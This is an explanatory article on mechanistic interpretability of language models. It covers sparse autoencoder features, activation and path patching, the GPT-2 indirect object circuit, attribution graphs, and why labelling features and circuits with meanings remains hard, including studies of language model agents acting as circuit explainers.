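# Semantic interpretation of features in language models: why assigning meaning to internal directions remains hard

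## What is a feature, and what does it mean to say what it represents?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers encode and how the network computes with them. Part of that research assigns meanings to patterns in the numbers, such as one that occurs with Arabic script and another that occurs with DNA sequences. Researchers now routinely find patterns that are active for some texts and not others, but many short descriptions of what these patterns represent look right and then fail when tested.

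### Activations, directions and projections

Before text enters a model, a program cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or, in scripts that are rare in the training data, a fragment of one character. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier token positions to the current one. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector after layer $\ell$ is a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write (leaving out some rescaling steps)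 as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, in the sense used from here on, is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

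A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. An activation's projection onto a direction measures how strongly that direction is present in it. We compute the projection by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. Suppose activations had three numbers and the direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation (2, 1, 2) has a projection of 1.2 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.8. The activation (4, 5, −3) has a projection of 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0, although its first number is twice as big, so ranking the two activations by their first number alone would put them in the wrong order.

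Much of the field assumes that properties of text correspond to directions of this kind, so that a projection measures how much of the property is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all properties work this way, from a weak version, in which some do. They find good support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

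A feature is a direction or learned unit that a researcher treats as a candidate for representing one property of the text. Definitions differ in how much they require. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for structures whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any subspace of the representation and leaves it to experiments to determine whether that subspace means anything. The looser definition is safer for discussing labels because it does not assume what the experiments are meant to test.

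### Why single neurons made poor units

Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, were the obvious candidates for meaningful units, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated properties. Such a unit is called polysemantic, and no short label fits it. A team at the AI company Anthropic trained a very small transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons, to test a method of extracting units that are easier to interpret than neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that one of this model's neurons fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

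A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three can share it at angles of 120 degrees. If only property A is present, at strength 1, the projections on the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and counting negative values as "absent" recovers A correctly. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the projection on each of their directions is 0.5, half the true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel to zero. So the method works only when few properties are present at once. The number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features. But each neuron's axis then overlaps with many feature directions,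 which makes the neuron look polysemantic.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons, and Bricken and colleagues show why with a toy example. In it, four mutually exclusive, equally common properties each determine the next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one property, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and must otherwise guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two properties, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, even though there is no superposition.

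### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, something has to search for them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit is called an SAE feature. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is on an activation $x$, and a decoder adds the features back together:

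$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is a direction, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each row. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The vector $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes to the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$.

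Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

The left-hand term measures reconstruction, how far the rebuilt activation lies from the original. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this term keeps the encoder from producing a sparse code that loses what the activation contained. The right-hand term measures sparsity and grows with the total activity of the features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to reconstruction. If $\lambda$ were zero, nothing would push features to stay off, and if it were very large, the loss would be lowest with all of them off. Counting active features would be a more natural penalty than summing their activity, but a count provides almost no gradient for training. Researchers also usually hold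 each $d_i$ to length 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without making the features any sparser. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from their one-layer model, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

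The SAE's training objective doesn't measure what a feature means or how the model later uses the activation. It also can't separate properties that always occur together. If every Arabic passage in the data were a news report, no SAE could separate the script from the genre by reconstruction alone. Training produces a numbered list of directions, and a person or a model must then write a label for each one, a short description of what the feature represents. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that the SAE only moves the annotation work from before training to after it, and that this work starts over with every new dictionary.

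Four other tools are common in this field. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. The researcher picks this property in advance, whereas with an SAE the researcher interprets the features after training. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. For example, a researcher might take an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is", insert it into a run on "the capital of France is", and check whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task.

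### What is represented, and what is done with it

Davies and Khakzar divide this work into semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties a network learns and represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on its representations. Testing whether a language model's activations encode syntactic dependencies is an example of semantic interpretation. Their standard example of algorithmic interpretation is the induction circuit. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the circuit finds the earlier occurrence of "Durs" and raises the probability of "ley", which followed it there. The same explanation would apply to any other repeated string, and it doesn't show whether the model represents Petunia as a person, a wife or a character in a novel.

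Probes, neuron studies and SAEs fall on the semantic side of this division, and circuit studies fall on the algorithmic side. The two sides overlap in practice, because a claim that a model *uses* a representation is partly a claim about the model's operations.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe interpretability research as a cycle. Researchers decompose the network into parts, for instance with an SAE, describe what each part does, and then validate the description by checking whether it predicts how the network behaves. When a description fails, either it was wrong or the decomposition divided the network into the wrong parts, and it is often unclear which. A label therefore starts as a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that faithful explanations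 are hard to tell from merely plausible ones.

They also note that a description can cover what makes a part activate or what happens afterward, and ideally would cover both. For labels, it helps to divide this distinction further.

### Three claims that one label can make

Feature A/1/3450, number 3450 in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 features, is labelled "Arabic script". It makes a good test case because a computer can recognise Arabic characters without using the label. It is also an unusually easy case, and Bricken and colleagues say they picked it and a few similar features for that reason.

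The label "Arabic script" accurately describes most of what activates the feature. Bricken and colleagues scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training data overall. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. However, the feature does not fire on some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, which activates a different Arabic feature. When a character is split across several tokens, the feature typically fires only on the last. Over 40 million tokens, its activation correlates at 0.74 with the Arabic script score. It also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so "Arabic language" would have been the wrong label.

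Examining individual neurons would not have revealed this feature. A search for neurons with Arabic script among the twenty examples that activated them most strongly found only one neuron, and only one of its examples contained Arabic script. In the feature's direction, 27 neurons have a weight of at least 0.1, and the neuron whose activity tracks the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

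The label "Arabic script" can also be a claim about how the feature affects the model's output. Multiplying the feature's direction through the remaining weights gives its approximate effect on every token's logit. Most of these effects are near zero, and a small group of large positive ones belongs to Arabic characters and the fragments that make them up. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero on real text and reran the model, it got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and reported that the continuation fitted the label.

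The remaining claim is about what the model uses the feature for. In a one-layer model, this is nearly the same as the feature's effect on the output, since almost nothing lies between the MLP and the logits. In the middle of a deep model, a similar feature could have several uses. It might keep the answer in the script of the question, mark where a foreign passage begins so that a later attention head can find it, or feed a decision about which language to translate from. A feature that fires only on Arabic script could serve any of these purposes. Philosophical accounts of representation tend to make use part of the definition. For example, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that a pattern carry information, be used and be capable of misrepresenting.

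### Why evidence for one claim does not carry over

The construction of an SAE does not guarantee that a feature's trigger and effect will match as cleanly as they do in the Arabic case. The encoder row that decides when a feature is on and the decoder direction it contributes are separate vectors. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used this separation to study each side from the weights alone. They compared encoder vectors with the model's input embeddings to see whether a feature recognised a coherent group of tokens, and decoder vectors with the unembedding to see whether it promoted such a group.

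In Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognised coherent input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features that promoted coherent output tokens rose from near zero to more than 50% at the last layer. An early feature in Llama can therefore have a good input label but no readable output label. In the Gemma 2 models, which share one matrix between input and output, both measures were high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. Liu and Deng also tested the output measure by deleting flagged features. The logit of the deleted feature's top token moved more than it did for a matched control in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, which supports the measure.

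*From Input to Output* (2026), a study of an automated labelling agent, supports the same conclusion. Descriptions of what activates a feature were most reliable at layer 0, where they scored 0.960. The agent's initial descriptions of output effects scored only 0.230 at that layer and 0.468 at layer 24. After the agent revised the output descriptions several times, both scores rose to about 0.7, so part of the gap between input and output scores came from poor first drafts. But the agent still had to find the output description separately, since it could not be derived from the good input description.

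A feature's effect on the output also doesn't establish what activates it. Suppose turning up a feature raises the logits of Arabic characters. The feature might fire on Arabic text, or on the English words "translated into Arabic" just before the script begins, and steering alone would not show which.

Whether the model uses a feature is harder to establish than either. Davies and Khakzar point out that probes measure what can be predicted from an activation, and the model may never use that information. Likewise, the model may not use a feature that tracks Arabic script perfectly. Bricken and colleagues recognised that an SAE trained only on activations could pick up structure in the data that has no bearing on the network's function, so they tested the effect of deleting the feature. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.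 Observing that an activation goes along with a behaviour shows association. Changing the activation and watching the behaviour shows an effect under the conditions tested. Saying what would have happened on one particular input, had the activation been different, is a counterfactual claim. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. For example, an activation may predict a behaviour only because something earlier in the network causes both.

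They go further and argue that neither a label's success in predicting activations nor an intervention can establish precisely what a feature means. This seems right for the Arabic feature. The main obstacle is changing a sentence's script while keeping its tokens, likely subject and likely continuations fixed, which is much harder than rerunning the network on the same sentence with the feature set to zero.

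A feature can also matter a great deal to a task without having any stable effect that a label could name. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) deleted the same feature in many different contexts in the model Gemma-2-2B and found that the resulting changes in the logits seldom pointed the same way. They distinguish value-like features, tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying whatever word the prompt calls for. In one of their tasks, the model had to learn from the prompt which arbitrary word went with which trigger words. Deleting nine features cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting nine others of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The model depended on the first nine, yet the effects of pointer-like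 features were scattered across the vocabulary, as one would expect when the right answer changes with every prompt. A list of the tokens that such a feature promotes would not show what the feature does. A/1/3450 looks value-like because it steadily promotes one set of characters, which is part of why it was so easy to label.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, sets different standards of evidence for different claims. A description of a feature has weak support if it rests on selected examples, stronger support if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen text, and stronger still if it holds up on near-misses and distinguishes the feature from its neighbours. An edit to the feature that has the predicted result is only moderate evidence that the feature plays a role in the model's own computation.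 Stronger evidence requires controlling for the SAE's reconstruction error and testing alternative pathways. By these standards, the claim about what triggers the Arabic feature is well supported, and the claim about its role is moderately supported.

Alternative pathways matter because they can make an edit misleading in two ways. The edit may act through a pathway that is inactive in the unedited model, so the output changes as predicted even though the model normally does something else. Or a deletion may change nothing because another part of the network does the same job. The Arabic features show how easily this second problem could arise. A/1/3450 does not activate on "al-", but its neighbour A/1/3134 does. If the two had overlapped completely, deleting either one could have left the predictions unchanged, and the experiment would have suggested that the model used neither.

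## Why does tracing a circuit not tell us what information passes through it?

Researchers usually find a circuit by changing activations inside the model and keeping the components where a change alters the answer. This shows which components matter to the task and which later components depend on them, but not what their activations represent, because losing any of several kinds of information could change the answer in the same way.

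### Patching compares two prompts

Take "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", and assume that each country name is a single token, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the France prompt and subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". Suppose the difference is 4.
2. Run the model on the Italy prompt and save its activations. Suppose the same difference is now −4.
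3. Run the France prompt again, but replace the activation of one component at one position with the value saved from the Italy prompt. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure the difference again. If it is still 4, the replacement had no effect, and if it is −4, the replacement changed the answer completely.

Repeating this for every component and position shows which replacements change the answer. Suppose that in the early layers only replacements at the country name change it, and in the late layers only replacements at "is" do. Attention must then have moved something from the country name to "is" in the layers between.

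A traced circuit doesn't show what information passes through it. France and Italy differ in name, language, location and capital, and the replacement swaps all of these at once. The difference could shift from 4 to −4 whether a head copies the word "France", passes on "Paris" or passes on "a country where people speak French".

Patching also can't detect information that the two prompts share. Both prompts ask for a capital, so if some component represents "the answer is a city", its activation is the same in both runs. Replacing it with an identical activation has no effect, however much the model depends on that component. To find it, we would need a different second prompt, such as "the currency of France is". But both prompts would then be about France, so the experiment would miss the components that distinguish France from Italy.

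Activation patching also can't show which later component responded directly to a change in an early one, because the change spreads through everything after it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to isolate one connection at a time. The method works on attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. A head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The better the match, the more the head attends to that position and the more of its content, called the value, the head brings forward.

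To test whether an early head (the sender) directly affects the query of a later head (the receiver), path patching takes these steps:

1. Run both prompts and save their activations.
2. Run the France prompt with the sender set to its Italy value and every other head held at its France value. The MLPs recompute their outputs.
3. Save the query that the receiver would have computed in this run.
4. Run the France prompt once more, changing only the receiver's query to the saved one. Let the model recompute everything after it, and measure the difference between the logits.

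If the difference drops, researchers draw an arrow from the sender to the receiver. The arrow means that something differing between the prompts travels by this route and affects the answer. Like ordinary patching, this method doesn't identify what that something is.

### Name or position: the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. The comparison prompts used for patching had the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

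Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits and found three heads in the late layers that had a large positive effect on the difference. They called these heads name movers because the heads attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whichever name they attended to. To test the copying, they simulated the heads attending fully to one name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

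Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers to Mary rather than John. By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called these S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject.

At this point the researchers knew where the heads were and what effect they had, but not what information they passed on. The heads could have been passing on the name itself, making the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. Or they could have been passing on the position where the repeated name first appeared, making the name movers attend less to that position whichever name is there. In the original prompts, the name and the position point to the same word. The comparison prompts,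 with their three new names, remove both signals, so more patching between these two sets of prompts could not have separated them.

So Wang and colleagues wrote new prompts. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John, but it first occurs in the other position. If Mary gives the drink in that sentence, the repeated name changes and the position is the original one. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones, while keeping the pattern of repetition, leaves the position information intact and makes the name information useless. Combining these changes gave six sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the four heads from each set, inserted them into runs on the original prompts, and measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John":

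| Name signal from the four heads | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original (John) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted (Mary) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and position matters more. With the right name and the wrong position, the model preferred "John". The six results fit a simple sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

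where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or inverted name. The average error was 7% of the original difference.

This experiment is convincing because it varies two properties independently, which also works for testing what a single feature responds to. But it tests only the two candidates Wang and colleagues thought of. All six sets contain a repeated name, so the experiment couldn't show whether the heads also signal that a repetition occurred. It is also unclear exactly what the position signal is. When they lengthened the text before the names without changing the distance between the two occurrences of the subject, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56). This suggests that the heads encode a relative position, but Wang and colleagues say they have no complete answer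 for either signal.

The position information came from earlier heads, some of which were induction heads. In the "Dursley" example, such heads raise the probability of the token that followed an earlier occurrence. Here, their output mainly gave later heads the position of the earlier occurrence. Patching the earlier heads' outputs to carry a different position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while patching them to carry a different name had less than 8% of that effect. Someone who identified the induction heads by their attention pattern and assumed they played their usual role would have been wrong about what they contributed to this task.

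A head's name can also fail to describe what it does on new text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work on the same task had named a "previous-token head". On 150 examples from a general text dataset, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### Circuits built from labelled features

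An attention head can carry several kinds of information at once, as the S-inhibition heads do. Each SAE feature is supposed to carry only one kind, so a circuit made of SAE features, called a sparse feature circuit, might be easier to interpret. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) built such circuits using a method that Marks and colleagues had developed.

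The method looks for features whose deletion would change some measure $m$ of the model's behaviour. Deleting tens of thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so the method estimates the effect of a feature with activation $a$ as

$$a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

the feature's activation times the rate at which $m$ changes with it. A straight-line estimate can be far off when the true relationship curves. Hanna and Mueller therefore averaged the rate over several values between zero and $a$. Features with large estimated effects became the nodes of the circuit, and strong effects of one feature on another became its edges.

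They studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. Most readers of "After the politician signed the bill" assume the politician signed the bill, and expect a comma next. If the next word is "was", the bill is instead the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous, because the song could be what the guitarist knew or the subject of a clause such as "the song was too long". The measure $m$ compared the probability of a comma or full stop with the probability of "was".

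In Pythia-70m, a very small model, the circuit had 65 features for the "politician" type of sentence and 155 for the "guitarist" type. Hanna and Mueller labelled them all by hand from the passages that activated them most, because they found that language models were poor at labelling syntactic features. Most features responded to a single word. One was active only on "the", which fits either reading, but still affected the result. Later layers had features labelled "ends of subordinate clauses", "subjects of sentential clauses" and "object nouns", among others. Other features affected the result but had no discernible meaning, and Hanna and Mueller left these out of the analysis.

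The labelled features didn't account for the model's behaviour very well. To measure this, Hanna and Mueller calculated faithfulness:

$$F = \text{average of } \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})} .$$

For this calculation, $m$ was the difference between the two continuations' logits, and "nothing" refers to the model with all features deleted. A perfect circuit would score 1. The 155-feature circuit scored 0.20, so it recovered a fifth of the model's preference. The 65-feature circuit scored 3.48, so its preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's. Hanna and Mueller think it probably lacks many features that push towards the other reading. The calculation also helped the circuits by keeping every feature in the embedding and first layer, whether or not it belonged to the circuit. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds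 of features in Pythia and thousands in the larger Gemma-2-2B, too many to label by hand.

Hanna and Mueller tested the labels by intervening on the features. For the "politician" sentences, they turned subject features up and object features off at the last noun, and adjusted the clause-end features to match. The model then favoured "was" over the comma. The opposite changes reversed its preference on the "guitarist" sentences, while changing random features had no effect. The results held on a larger set, with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

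This shows that the features push in the direction their labels predict. But features that represented "a verb comes next" would also have raised the probability of "was", so the test can't confirm that these features represent subjecthood. Hanna and Mueller found better evidence for the syntactic reading in a separate test. They trained probes to predict grammatical relations from Pythia's activations, then looked for the features that most affected the probes' predictions. In two of the later layers, these included 35 to 45% of the circuit's features, far more than chance would produce.

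Even if the labels are right, they don't show how widely the model uses the features. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2B questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" about "The boy fed the chicken smiled". A reader who parses the sentence correctly would answer no. The model answered such questions correctly 71 to 83% of the time, but the circuits for answering them shared almost no features with the circuits for predicting the next word (0% and 0.2%). Many of the most influential features just promoted "Yes" or "No". We would have expected a model with a feature for subjects to use it here, but it mostly didn't.

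### Naming the nodes of an attribution graph

Attribution graphs apply the same idea to single prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce an MLP's output using sparse features. For a given prompt, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active feature and input token on every other feature and on the output. The graph also has error nodes for what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

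Even a short prompt produces a graph with hundreds or thousands of features. To make the graph readable, researchers group features that seem to represent similar things into named supernodes. In the standard example, the prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and a "Texas" supernode links "Dallas" to "Austin". The arrows come from a calculation, but a person chose the name "Texas". Grouping and naming the nodes of one graph can take one to two hours.

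Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to derive the names from the features' behaviour. A language model wrote four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Birardi and Paulo recorded where each feature was most active on these prompts, then used fixed rules to assign it one of four roles. A feature that always peaks on the same content word, or on a small family of related ones, is named after the word on which it is most active. A feature in the later layers that peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before a content word gets a name such as "Say (Austin)". The remaining features respond diffusely and get names such as "(containing) related".

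The extra prompts helped in labeling one feature that was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and so looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", and it was most active just before "capital", so its label under the rules was "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a published human annotation sorted 21 features into five supernodes. To test both groupings, they took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each prompt's state and amplified the features for Texas. The answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human groups and none with random features. Amplifying the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of name, changed the answer to Austin for at most 6 states. Across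 all pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer in 72.8% of cases, but for prompts about painters they did so in 18.9%.

These tests support the grouping more than the exact names. Amplifying a group could produce "Austin" whether its features represented Texas, Dallas or the answer itself. The naming rules also use words from the prompts, so a feature for "places in the American South" might be named "Texas".

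Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, took a simpler approach. They had a language model describe each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes, then sort the descriptions into named groups. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less probable, and amplifying them made it more probable. However, the annotating model saw the prompt and the most likely answers when it chose the groups, and anyone who reads the Dallas prompt would expect a group for Texas. On arithmetic, where the intermediate steps are less obvious, the group names were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

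### Different explanations can fit the same behaviour

Both automatic methods start from one graph and search for the right names. But several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, and several sets of names may fit each circuit.

The indirect object study already contained a mild case of this problem. Wang and colleagues' full circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's average logit difference. A smaller circuit came even closer to the model's performance, though it lacked some of those heads, including backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers are missing. Removing all three main name movers from the model lowered the logit difference by only 5%. The full circuit was more complete because it included the backups, but a targeted search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently.

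In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

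A circuit with fixed weights can have many interpretations because a neuron's activation is a number, and someone has to decide which numbers stand for "true". Suppose a neuron's value is 2 if either input is on and 0 if both are off. The neuron computes "A or B" if 2 means true, but "neither A nor B" if 0 means true. In the second case, we must then interpret the next neuron as computing a different function of it to reach the same output. Both interpretations predict every activation and answer, but they assign opposite labels to the neuron.

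Méloux and colleagues also started with candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network whose states matched the algorithm's intermediate steps, including under intervention. They found two algorithms that fitted the XOR network and 159 ways of mapping them onto it. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms pass different information through their intermediate steps, so labels based on one would be wrong for the other.

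XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is unusually little evidence for ruling out explanations. A language model can be tested on far more varied text, which should eliminate many candidates. But Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in larger networks, including 3,209 circuits in one that classified handwritten digits. They suggest that any explanation that lets researchers predict and control a model may be good enough if that is all they want, but that finding out what the model is really computing requires stricter criteria than the field now uses. Labels need those stricter criteria because a label is meant to describe what a feature represents.

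Researchers can't assume that two circuits with the same score contain the same information. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make in a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It also describes work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the statistics of the input while keeping the task the same and found that circuits with different structures implemented the same computation. The two findings can both be true, since they concern different sources of variation.

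### Language models as circuit explainers

Finding circuits is now largely automatic, so researchers are asking whether language model agents can also explain them. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for patching and for inspecting attention, and had it explain the heads and MLPs in six published circuits. Its explanations often matched the human ones. However, the model could list the heads in the indirect object circuit and their roles from memory, so some of the agreement may have come from its training data. It could also guess plausible roles for other circuits without running experiments. Memory doesn't explain all of the agreement, though, because the model's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise.

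*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 84 circuits from small transformers trained to follow known programs. The programs specify what each of the 163 components does. For example, one circuit computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its first MLP detects "x", and a later attention head combines the results.

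The agent observed a component, proposed a hypothesis, wrote code to test it by intervention, and tried again if the test failed. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models. For each component, it had to choose one of five general roles, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and describe what the component did in that task. The models chose the right role for 67 to 79% of components, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. Their descriptions were less accurate, scoring between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1. Recognising that a component combines information was evidently easier than stating what information it combines.

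The three strongest models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 93% of its code without errors, but its tests often failed to cover the whole hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis was that an MLP detected spam by combining features from earlier tokens. The planned experiment could show that the MLP affected spam detection, but not whether it combined features.

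Khan and colleagues also tested the agent on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's 10 component descriptions correct and the other 2 partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 1 right, mainly because it treated components as causes when their activations only correlated with the answer.

As a comparison, they gave 31 of the small circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same underlying model but no prescribed procedure. It described the overall tasks as accurately as the structured agent (0.767 for both), but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

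## What do a feature's strongest examples show, and what do they hide?

Hanna and Mueller labelled the features in their circuits by reading the passages on which each feature was most active. Most feature labels start this way. Reading these passages is quick and usually yields a plausible label, but it also yields plausible labels for randomly chosen directions. A label that fits the strongest examples also may not fit the weaker ones.

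### How labelling by inspection works

A researcher who labels a feature by inspection typically takes these steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record how active the feature is at every token.
2. Sort the tokens by activation and keep the top ten or twenty, each with the words around it. These are the top-activating examples.
3. Read them and look for something they share, such as a topic, a word or a grammatical form.
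4. Write it down as a short phrase.

*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) adapted this procedure from research on image networks, where people collected the images that most strongly activated a unit. The procedure rests on the explicit assumption that high activation values indicate importance.

Some labellers see more than examples. Bricken and colleagues built an interface that also showed how each feature affected the logits and what happened when it was deleted. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), labellers using their rubric rated their confidence in each interpretation from 0 to 3. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, used a shorter process. It condensed the top examples into a summary, derived a label from it, and checked the label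 against the strongest contexts again. That check can catch careless labels but not ones that fail on other text. The study sensibly treats its labels as brief anchors rather than definitive names.

Top examples also don't show how general the label should be, because they include no text where the feature doesn't activate. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but whose existing label was "third-person singular verbs". That label correctly describes "Hates", but it also covers thousands of verbs that don't activate the feature.

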